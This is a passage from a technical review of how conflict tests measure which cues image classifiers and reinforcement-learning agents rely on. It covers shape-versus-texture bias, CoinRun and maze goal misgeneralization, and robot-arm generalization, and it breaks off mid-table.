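The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance if both policies ran on a similar number of levels. With 50,000 levels, the trained agent's score has a standard error of only about 0.2 points. But the trained agent has learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survives longer and passes more coins even if it isn't seeking them. Armstrong and colleagues think this may account for the whole gap, and they describe a level where the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

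The bias could also run the other way. A policy that jumps at random covers more of a level's height than one that takes an efficient route, and may hit coins that a skilled agent would pass underneath. A trained agent with a slight tendency to go for coins might then score no better than the random one. Testing with an invisible coin avoids both problems because it compares the agent with itself.

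The random policy missed 44.5% of the coins, and the trained agent's advantage over it is about 8% of that. But some coins may be very hard to reach, so 100% isn't a realistic ceiling. Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to present a proprietary method that gives an agent a second goal to consider. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward, and the method produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to the right-hand end and one to the coin. A person could then choose between them. After further training on the coin goal, the agent turned back for coins that the ordinary agent left behind, and it collected 71.70% of all coins. A version that pursued the average of the two goals collected 65.42%.

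So even an agent that visibly goes after coins beat random jumping by only 16.2 points, and the ordinary agent's 3.63 points are more than a fifth of that. The coin score alone separates the two kinds of agent poorly. Watching whether the agent turns around after passing a coin is much more informative.

A gap of exactly zero would also not show that the coin had no effect during training. The coin could add to an agent's tendency to run right when coin and direction agree, but be too weak to turn the agent around when they conflict, like shape in the invented classifier that adds up points.

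The random policy's high score also weakens the argument from competence. If jumping to the right at random collects more than half of the coins, large parts of many CoinRun levels require little skill. The mazes are better evidence of competence, since an agent has to find its way through each one to reach the corner.

### Moving right or moving to the wall

An agent's competence shows that it is pursuing something, but not what. In training, the right-hand end of a CoinRun level had a tall wall as well as the coin, and was as far right as the agent could go. An agent heading for the wall would ignore a moved coin, just as an agent that always moves right would.

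Langosco and colleagues separated these two possibilities with a second conflict. They made it possible for the agent to walk through the end wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stay there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The network's second output behaved differently. Agents of this type have an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect and guides the actor's training. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor moved the agent on through the wall, and the estimate fell.

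To find out what the critic responded to, the researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also measured how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel and found it at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, though they allow that the coin might still matter somewhat.

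In CoinRun, the actor and the critic share most of their network and split only near the end, but they follow different cues. The actor follows direction and the critic follows the wall, and neither follows the coin that the agent was rewarded for reaching. It therefore makes little sense to ask which cue the network follows without specifying which output is meant.

The wall test has a weakness. In training, an episode ended as soon as the agent reached the coin, so the agent had no chance to learn what to do after reaching the wall. An agent that used the wall to find its way might continue right because it had never needed to stop. The 114 cases therefore rule out an agent that tries to stay at the wall, but the sight of the wall could still have helped guide it there.

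### Adding conflict levels to training

If an agent ignores the coin because position was just as good a guide in training, making position unreliable should change its behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ignored the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares reduced this further.

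The maze agents needed more variation in training than a few mazes with the cheese anywhere. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varied the size of this region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese in other parts of the maze, but they continued to use the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer reliably marked the cheese's exact location. A likely reason is that an agent can still do well on all of these mazes by heading for the corner and looking for cheese when it gets close.

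In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, spreading the training coins over just the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to collect coins anywhere in it. The training coins were never far from the end, but most training levels had a coin at least slightly out of place, compared with one level in fifty in Langosco and colleagues' mixture. Both the number of conflict levels and how far the coin is moved seem to matter, but neither study varied the two independently.

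Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for the smallest share of conflict levels that works. They built three simpler grid worlds and varied the share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Environment | Cues that agreed in most training levels | Share of conflict levels that ordinary training needed |
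|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese and the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and a dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | About 10% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin and the right-hand end | 2% was enough; they tried no smaller share |

The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. When training included fewer conflict levels than these, the agents still scored well on ordinary levels but pursued the wrong goal on conflict levels, even though they had encountered some and missed out on reward there.

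A proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues explains why this can happen. Suppose the highest reward an agent can get in a level is 1, and 1% of the training levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training never produces a perfect agent, and if it ends with one within 0.01 of the best average, it may end with this one. In general, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can count as approximately optimal whenever the share of conflict levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average. The proof shows that such an agent is possible, but whether training produces it depends on what the network learns most easily.

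Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between what the agent earned in a level and what the best possible agent would have earned. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is out of place, so the method trains it on more of those levels. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of the levels were conflict levels, and some worked with fewer. But the method depends on a good estimate of the best possible score. In keys and chests, one version that estimated this from the agent's own past results did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs some conflict levels to start with, or a way to create them by editing other levels.

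Shah and colleagues report a case where the conflict arises without anyone moving an object. Their agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and then played for 200 steps. Once it had destroyed all the monsters, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced levels without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

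These results support the idea that agents follow position because training does too little to discourage it. They also show that the same kind of network can recognize a coin and turn back for it, so inability doesn't explain why the original agents ignored coins. But these are new agents with different training, so their success, like that of the classifiers trained on stylized images, doesn't show how much the coin contributed in the agent that saw coins only at the end.

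### More recent agents and robot arms

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young tested the choice between color and shape on a much larger scale than the test with the gem and the line. They trained agents to find one colored shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then offered them two objects at a time. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of objects made from four colors and six shapes, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps.

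An agent merely confused by unfamiliar objects would choose inconsistently. Brown and Young tested for this by giving each object a score for each agent, using the difference between two scores to predict how often the agent picks one object over the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although the agents had never had to choose between such objects in training. This check would also be useful for image classifiers.

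In these mazes, shape usually influenced agents more than color did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line. The strength of the preference also depended on the particular shape or color. The cross had the strongest influence on what agents pursued later, and black had the weakest. Each agent came from a single training run, but this part of the study included 108 agents. One yellow gem and one red line are too little evidence to conclude that agents prefer color in general.

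In the grid-world training levels in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava that the agent had to avoid never moved. The test moved both, so a failure may come from how the agent searches for the goal or from how it avoids lava, and the outcome alone isn't enough to tell which. Unlike with a neural network, however, a person can read which cue this agent uses, because its policy is a decision tree in which each step checks whether a certain object is on a certain square near the agent.

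The question of competence arises again with robot arms. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated arm. The models learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, and in the demonstrations each object stays in nearly the same place. They succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks. When the researchers moved the objects, two of the models fell to zero success on every group of tasks, while the third, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group.

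The success rate of zero does not show how the arm failed, but in the episodes that Zhou and colleagues describe, it reached for the place where the object used to be. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and grasped at the air, and when they put a can of alphabet soup there, it picked up the soup. This resembles the behavior of the maze agent that goes to the empty corner. But Zhou and colleagues do not count how often the arm went to the old place, so it is uncertain how many of the failures were of this kind. A moved object also requires a different motion, and a model that has only learned to replay one motion may lack the skill to reach the new place, which would be a failure of capability by Shah and colleagues' definition.

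More varied training also seems to help here. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained a much smaller model on about 130,000 generated demonstrations in which almost no object stayed in its original place. On three of the four groups of tasks with moved objects, it succeeded 53%, 51% and 94% of the time, compared with at most 20% for any earlier model. When they moved the target object by 28 centimeters, it still succeeded in 86.5% of episodes. However, they were testing their own model and trained it only once. They also changed its input, using a separate part of the system to find the objects in the camera image and pass on a list of their positions, so the improvement can't be credited to the new demonstrations alone.

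They ran another conflict test by shuffling the positions in the list while leaving the camera images correct, and success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The arm evidently depends on the list and cannot use the images to correct for a wrong one. The drop doesn't show by itself that the arm went where the shuffled list indicated. Showing that would require recording where the arm reached, just as the CoinRun test has to record whether an agent that missed the coin got to the end of the level.

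## The objection that the test measures its stimuli and its score

To set shape against texture, the experimenter has to create images such as a cat with elephant skin. If this process makes the skin easier to recognize than the cat, a network may answer "elephant" without having any general preference for texture. The result also depends on which answers the experimenter counts. Kim and colleagues find both problems in the standard conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues and offer a replacement. Tests on agents have a similar problem, because even a plain colored shape in a maze may look very different in the agent's input than it does on the experimenter's screen.

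### What style transfer does to the cues

Style transfer treats a trained network's features for the object picture as the shape, and certain statistics of the network's features for the other picture as the texture. These definitions may not match what people mean by shape and texture.

Kim and colleagues compared accuracy across categories. If the conflict images preserved an object's whole shape, networks should do best on the categories they also recognize well from silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the transferred shapes correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the images seem to preserve local contours better than the overall outline. Accuracy on the transferred textures also correlated somewhat with accuracy on the shape pictures, which suggests that the textures contain some shape information. With only 16 categories, these correlations are not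 strong evidence, but the explanation is plausible. The "texture" of a bottle in this set is an image of many bottles, and a network that answers "bottle" may have recognized the shape of a small one. Burgert and colleagues add that the transfer also carries over the texture's color.

The procedure also doesn't control how strong each cue is. In one image, elephant skin almost completely hides the shape of a keyboard, and in another, a pattern of clocks hides a bear. Geirhos and colleagues made sure that their four networks recognized every source picture, but combining a recognizable shape and texture can still produce an unrecognizable image.

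Even people have trouble with these images. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images, they got 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures right. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people recognized almost all of the original texture pictures, so style transfer probably made many textures hard to name.

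This weakens the evidence about humans in the original comparison. People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue, but if they couldn't name more than half of the textures, shape was often the only answer they had. Some volunteers still leaned toward shape when told to click on the texture, and Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that people find shape extremely hard to ignore. But some of these volunteers may not have known what the texture was.

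Networks also do badly on the images. The table gives the average accuracy that Kim and colleagues report for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

| Images and permitted answers | Shape correct | Texture correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict images, all labels | 4% | 21% |
| Conflict images, restricted labels | 20% | 30% |
| Replacement images, all labels | 46% | 63% |

The 4% is not as bad as it looks, because a network gives only one first choice per image and that choice cannot match both texture and shape. The test is supposed to produce a low score on the cue the network relies on less. The sum of the two scores is a better guide to the quality of the images. With all labels allowed, the networks' first choice matched neither cue about 75% of the time. Each replacement image carries only one cue, so a network could in principle score 100% on both cues, and the bottom row is not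 directly comparable with the others.

### Two faults in the score

Because the shape bias is a ratio, a network with accuracies of 8% on shape and 2% on texture has the same 80% shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. Some of the ResNet-50 networks that Kim and colleagues compared show how misleading this can be. In the table, sensitivity is their own measure of how well a network recognizes each cue by itself, on a scale from 0 to 1.

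| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias, all labels | Shape bias, restricted labels | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Mixed and partly masked images | 20% | 20% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Strong adversarial training | 90% | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Of the three networks, the one with by far the highest shape bias is the worst at recognizing shapes, and the one that recognizes shapes best has about the same shape bias as the ordinary network. Anyone who used the score to choose a network for recognizing objects by outline would choose the wrong one. The sensitivities show that a higher shape bias need not mean better use of shape, but they don't prove that the conflict results are wrong, because they come from different images.

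*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reaches the same conclusion with a test in which local texture cannot help. Both images in a pair consist of the same 16 square patches, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognizes both. Training on stylized images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units all raised shape bias considerably, with little or no gain on the paired images. The two scores had a correlation of 0.64 across 86 networks, so shape bias is informative but a poor substitute for measuring shape recognition directly.

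The other fault is that restricting the labels can change a network's answer from "rabbit" to its second choice, "cat". Kim and colleagues list 14 convolutional networks with ordinary training, and restricting the labels changed the shape bias of each by less than seven percentage points. But the adversarially trained network in the table moved by about 16. Their average accuracies for restricted labels, 20% and 30%, imply a shape bias of 40%, yet only one of the 14 networks scored above 30%. The averages and the individual scores can't come from the same count, so the averages need some caution.

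Restricting the labels also makes the comparison with humans fairer, because the human volunteers chose among 16 icons and a network choosing among 1,000 classes would face a harder task. Reporting results both with and without the restriction is sensible.

### A score based on ranks

REFINED-BIAS, the replacement from Kim and colleagues, changes both the images and the score. They chose ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that people recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. They collected 300 pictures of each. For the shape images, they blurred the object's surface and drew its remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from the object's interior and rearranged them so that no outline remained.

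People found these images much easier, naming 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.79. Part of the improvement comes from the task, because these 66 people named one cue per image, while the 22 people in the other group named two. Choosing categories with distinctive cues must also explain part of it.

The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of all labels:

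shape sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct shape label)

If a network ranks the correct shape label first on one image, second on another and tenth on a third, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53. Its accuracy would be 0.33, because accuracy counts only first-place rankings. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way, and shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

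This deals with the restricted labels, and publishing both sensitivities distinguishes a weak network from a strong one. The preference is still a ratio, though, so it should be reported with the sensitivities, just as shape bias should be reported with the accuracies. The scale is also steep, since a network's drop from first place to second lowers its score by 0.5, and a drop from second to hundredth lowers it by only another 0.49.

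A bigger limitation is that REFINED-BIAS contains no conflict. The invented classifier that gives shape 1 point and texture 4 would recognize every shape image and every texture image, so its preference would be an even 50%, although it chooses texture whenever the two conflict. The ordinary ResNet-50 is close to this case, with sensitivities of 0.56 and 0.57. Kim and colleagues take the near-even result as a sign that the conflict images overstate this network's preference for texture. But both results may be correct, since a network can recognize two cues about equally well and still follow one of them when they conflict.

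The choice of categories also affects the score. A low shape sensitivity may mean that the network recognizes shapes poorly, or just that hourglasses are harder for it to recognize than strawberries. When Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison with categories that lack a distinctive cue, most of their results disappeared. For example, training meant to emphasize shape had raised shape preference significantly on the chosen categories (p = 0.018), but had no detectable effect on the others (p = 0.919). Their shape images, white contours on black, are also the sort of unfamiliar image that led Geirhos and colleagues to give up testing each cue alone. Kim and colleagues answer that networks recognize their images far more often than the old ones. This is true, but the networks' 46% accuracy on shapes is still well below their accuracy on photographs.

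### Removing texture from the background

In the style-transferred images, a texture such as elephant skin fills the whole picture instead of stopping at the edge of the animal, as real skin does. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested how much of the preference for texture comes from the background. They laid a white mask over everything outside the object and varied its opacity in six steps, from fully transparent to solid white.

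They also replaced the labels with a procedure modeled on word-learning experiments with children. The network separately receives a reference image, an image with the same shape, and an image with the same texture. The researchers compare the activations in the layer just before the output and record which of the other two images is closer to the reference. This method counts every trial instead of discarding answers that match neither cue.

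On the original images, an ordinary ResNet-50 matched by shape in only 2% of trials. With the background completely white, it matched by shape slightly more than half the time. Two vision transformers (a newer type of image network) and a network trained on video from a child's head camera reached 70% to 80%. Shape matches increased with every step of the mask in all the networks. The original scoring by labels produced a very similar pattern in the networks that allowed it, so the new procedure doesn't explain the change.

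Suspiciously, a ResNet-50 with random weights also matched strongly by shape, perhaps because two objects with the same outline in the same place share many pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore shrank the objects and moved them to random positions. The networks still matched by shape more often than by texture at every size, though less uniformly than before. When they used 16 unfamiliar shapes and 16 unfamiliar textures, shape matches became less common, and some networks matched by texture more often when the objects were large, perhaps because larger objects show more of their texture.

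So the same ResNet-50 can appear to rely almost entirely on texture or to favor shape slightly, depending on the background. The white background isn't clearly the correct version, even though it keeps the texture on the object, because the mask both removes texture and makes the outline stand out. The two cues aren't obviously equally strong at any point on this scale, and photographs, which have backgrounds of their own, don't correspond to either end. Tartaglini and colleagues write that "no single test seems to tell the whole story."

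The results are more useful for comparing networks on the same images. ResNet-50 needed a completely white background to choose shape slightly more than half the time, while the vision transformers chose it much more often. The comparison with people is less reliable. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that the volunteers in Geirhos and colleagues' study answered by clicking icons that showed each object's shape, which may have nudged them toward shape when they recognized both cues.

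### The line, the gem and the color channels

In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later went to a yellow gem rather than a red line in 89% of trials. This looked like a preference for color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined the result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents and running over 10 million test episodes.

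The line was missing from the agent's view about 50% of the time, and the gem about 20%. The game draws the maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent, which leaves an object in a large maze with only a few pixels or none. The objects also differed unintentionally. The two yellows were slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

A rough calculation shows how much the shrinking could matter. Suppose the line and the gem vanish independently. An agent with no preference, which goes to whichever object is visible and picks at random if both or neither are, would reach the gem first in 65% of mazes. An agent that always chose the gem when both were visible would reach it first in 85%. The reported 89% is close to 85%, so the preference was probably real, but part of the gap between 89% and 50% comes from the image size.

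Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a cleaner version with 5×5 mazes, objects that never vanished, pure colors and no dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They also measured accidental pickups. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as the score of an agent with a complete preference.

They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference and were just as good at getting through the maze. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line. Someone who ran only this second test could have reported a preference for shape.

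The proposed explanation is that the agents don't respond to color as people do. Each agent receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line appears in two of the grids, and an agent can learn to find it with either one. Nothing in training favors one of these two grids over the other.

| Objects in the test | Agent that uses the red grid | Agent that uses the green grid |
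|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Can detect both | Can detect only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Can detect only the gem | Can detect both |

If this is right, an agent that prefers a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this prediction on 100 agents trained against black backgrounds, because the usual backgrounds contain unequal amounts of the three colors. The agents' choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), less than the researchers had expected.

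The color grids can't fully explain the preference for the green line either. A pure green line and a pure yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that used only brightness there would not favor the line. The agents that did favor it must also have responded to its shape or to the absence of red. One agent chose a green line over a red line and a red line over a yellow gem, which suggests that it used both shape and color. A red line on black appears in only one grid, so the researchers expected agents trained on it to all generalize the same way. Instead, about half pursued a yellow line and half a red gem, which the researchers say they cannot explain.

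The experimenters therefore used "color" as a label for a difference between two objects, and the label covered at least two variables that an agent could use separately. "Texture" has the same problem in the photographs, where it covers surface pattern, color and small repeated shapes. A conflict test can show that the output follows one object or one source picture, but showing which property of that object or picture matters requires further tests that vary the properties one at a time.

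### Whether better stimuli answer the objection

A defender of cue conflict can accept most of these criticisms and reply that they call for better stimuli, not for a different method. The reply has some support from a test that doesn't use style transfer at all. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, made two altered versions of each photograph. One smooths away texture but keeps the edges, and the other destroys shape by filling 32 irregular cells with random pieces of the same picture. Because one version may be harder than the other, they divide a network's accuracy on each by the average of all the networks tested:

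shape score = (S / s) / (S / s + T / t)

Here S and T are the network's accuracy on the shape and texture versions, and s and t are the averages. Across 43 classifiers, this score correlated strongly with the old shape-bias score. The two shouldn't correlate if the old score reflected only the quirks of style transfer.

The two measures agree less on any one network's score. ResNet-101 scored 36% on the new measure and 18% on the old. ConvNeXt L, a more recent convolutional network, scored 56% and 35%, so it is biased toward shape by one measure and toward texture by the other. The 56% means that the network's advantage over the average was larger for shape, even though its accuracy was lower on the shape versions (84%) than on the texture versions (97%). Changing the stimuli seems to affect the order of the networks much less than it affects whether a given network counts as biased toward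 texture.

Another way to judge a test is to try it on a network whose reliance on shape or texture is already known. A BagNet limited to 9×9-pixel patches can't use the outline of a large object. It scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture on the images of Kim and colleagues, and its shape bias on the old conflict images was 5% to 7%. Both tests are right about this extreme case, but they give different results for networks such as the ordinary ResNet-50, for which nobody has an independent answer.

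The improved tests also disagree with one another. Kim and colleagues compared several of them on ResNet-50 networks with five kinds of training, four of which should increase the use of shape. Their own test detected an increase for all four, while the test using Tartaglini and colleagues' images detected no significant change for any. Kim and colleagues count this in favor of their test, but one purpose of such a test is to find out whether the training had the intended effect. Some of the comparisons were also small. On the old conflict images, all three networks trained to emphasize shape had a higher shape bias than the ordinary one, but with only three networks the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.181).

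The reply to this objection is strongest for the maze experiments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the vanishing line by checking the stimuli, and they found the role of the color grids by running more conflict tests with other colors. Their experiments give good reason to test many pairs of objects, as Brown and Young later did, and to include an invisible object to measure how often an agent reaches an object by accident. These checks are easier with a small maze, where training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours.

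Better stimuli don't help with the differences between agents that had the same training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, then gave each one 11 choices between two objects. One agent did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single pure color. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still moved through the maze efficiently. If the researchers had trained only Agent-439, they would have gotten a clear result from well-made stimuli, but it would have been wrong about the other 511 agents.

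## Whether removing a cue gives the same answer as opposing it

Better conflict images still don't show how well a network would do without the losing cue. Burgert and colleagues argue that researchers should instead remove one cue at a time, because texture may win conflicts only by being more salient. They concluded from their removal tests that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend mainly on *local shape*, the contours and parts visible within a small region. *Global shape*, the overall arrangement of those parts, mattered much less.

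Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that CNNs favor texture because of their architecture, and that removing a cue and opposing it both show this preference when the images are clean enough. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what counts as shape.

### How to remove shape, texture or color

To remove shape, Burgert and colleagues cut a photograph into square tiles and shuffled them. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 3×3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide. A tile that size can still hold a whole head or wheel, so the 3×3 shuffle removes mainly global shape. A 6×6 grid gives tiles about 37 pixels wide and also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels.

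For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar color. This smooths fur or gravel but keeps most sharp edges. For color, they converted the image to grayscale. They also tried a second method for each cue (rotating the tiles in place, Gaussian blur and shuffling the color channels), and most results were similar.

They then measured how the shape and texture alterations changed 800 ImageNet photographs. Their texture score combines brightness variation within small windows with the amount of fine detail. Their shape score compares the edges and brightness gradients of the altered image with those of the original. A score of 1 means no measured loss.

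| Alteration | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Tiles shuffled, 6×6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Tiles rotated, 6×6 grid | 1.00 | 0.29 |

By these measures, the filter leaves half of the texture, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling just because shuffling removes more of the cue it targets. Shuffling also adds fine detail along the edges of the tiles. Its perfect texture scores don't reflect this added detail, because Burgert and colleagues cap the score at 1.

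### What people and networks kept

The study with people used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph, either the original or one of four altered versions, for 200 milliseconds. They then chose from an alphabetical list of category names, or clicked "not clear". Using written names avoided any bias toward shape that icons, like those in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, might introduce.

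The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. A network that gets 95% of the originals and 76% of the filtered versions right therefore scores 80%.

| Who classified the images | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
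| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 (small convolutional network) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The case against texture bias depends on the column for local shape. The standard ResNet-50 lost slightly more when texture was removed than when global shape was removed, so these figures do not support the older idea that such networks recognize objects by their overall form. Burgert and colleagues accept this and suggest that the original conflict results may reflect dependence on local shape, since the transferred textures also contain small shapes.

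The 80% also depends on the choice of photographs. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and a network with a large margin on an image can lose a cue and still classify it correctly. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average accuracy kept was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. The ranking was the same overall and held in 88% of the classes, but removing texture caused nearly twice the loss seen on the selected photographs.

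The scoring was also strict, since an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the total probability. When Burgert and colleagues required only that the right category have the highest probability, the standard ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 28% to 36%.

Some results suggest that the method does not always favor shape and can detect reliance on texture where it exists. Zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have distinctive patterns, were among the classes least affected by the loss of local shape. Removing texture reduced performance much more for networks trained on satellite and aerial images than for those trained on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on medical images often depended on color.

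### Damage from the tiles themselves

Shuffling creates a grid of false edges, which might confuse a network even if it made little use of shape. Burgert and colleagues checked this by copying the two-pixel-wide tile borders from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. This adds the grid but leaves the object in place.

| Network and grid | Accuracy kept with grid lines only | Accuracy kept with shuffled tiles |
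|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training, 4×4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard training, 8×8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training, 4×4 | 87% | 84% |
| ConvNeXtV2, 8×8 | 91% | 35% |

The grid lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by almost half at 8×8, though the lines also interrupt some real contours. Shuffling the tiles reduced it far more, so Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines don't explain the whole effect. ConvNeXtV2 is the best evidence for this, because the lines barely affected it but it lost most of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled.

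Even a loss caused by moving the tiles is only weak evidence for shape. A BagNet with 33×33-pixel patches cannot process a whole object at once. Shuffling its input in tiles 37 pixels wide would leave only about 2% of its possible patches entirely within one tile. The rest would contain pieces of unrelated tiles, so shuffling would disrupt a network that recognizes a surface pattern 33 pixels wide as well as one that recognizes an eye or a beak.

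Training for newer networks often includes erasing parts of an image or pasting in parts of another, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may prepare a network for shuffled tiles. The rise from 28% to 62% in ResNet-50 may therefore come partly from familiarity with broken images rather than from broader use of the available cues.

### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to compare the two cues fairly by estimating how much category information each alteration destroys. Burgert and colleagues' shape score is a poor measure of that loss, because shifting a photograph sideways by five pixels lowers the score sharply even though people can still recognize the object.

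Their alternative begins with measurements of color and detail in different regions of each image. A statistical procedure finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the categories in the unaltered images. *J* is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and the damage from an alteration is

damage = 1 − *J* after the alteration / *J* before it

If *J* falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared accuracy at equal damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. This supports the view that the networks rely more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

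But something other than matching the damage may have reversed the result. Jiang and colleagues used smooth warping instead of shuffled tiles, and Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter used in the study with people. In their initial comparison, which used one typical strength of each alteration and no matching, four of the five networks already kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% after blurring and 72% after warping. Isolating the effect of matching would require applying it to shuffled tiles and bilateral filtering as well.

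The damage estimate may also count harmless changes as damage, because Jiang and colleagues fitted it to 800 images with up to 512 dimensions each and then measured the original *J* on the same images. With so many dimensions, the fit can separate those images partly by chance. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusions depend on the choice of alterations, models, images and measurements. Their result is a good reason not to treat Burgert and colleagues' ranking as settled, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking.

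### Grating squares and dotted circles

Kayyam makes the related objection that removal tests never eliminate either cue completely. The bilateral filter, for example, leaves half of the measured texture, so a network that keeps 80% of its accuracy after filtering may be using what remains. Burgert and colleagues list incomplete removal as a limitation of their own study.

The other objection concerns the word "shape". The same paper, *Position*, argues in its abstract that evidence for shape bias usually reflects sensitivity to local fragments of contour, not an understanding of how the parts of an object relate. This doesn't contradict Burgert and colleagues' measurements, because they claim that networks rely on local shape. But it does mean that their title, which denies texture bias, suggests stronger support for shape than they found.

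Kayyam also criticizes the standard conflict images for spreading texture over the background, and prefers the design of Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), who filled an object's silhouette with another object's surface. To compare the two methods, Kayyam trained networks from scratch on 5,000 images of 28×28 pixels, with objects that varied in size and position. Every square contained a grating and every circle contained dots, so shape or texture alone was enough to learn the task. Kayyam then tested the networks in four conditions.

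| Condition | Image |
|---|---|
| Both cues agree | Grating square or dotted circle |
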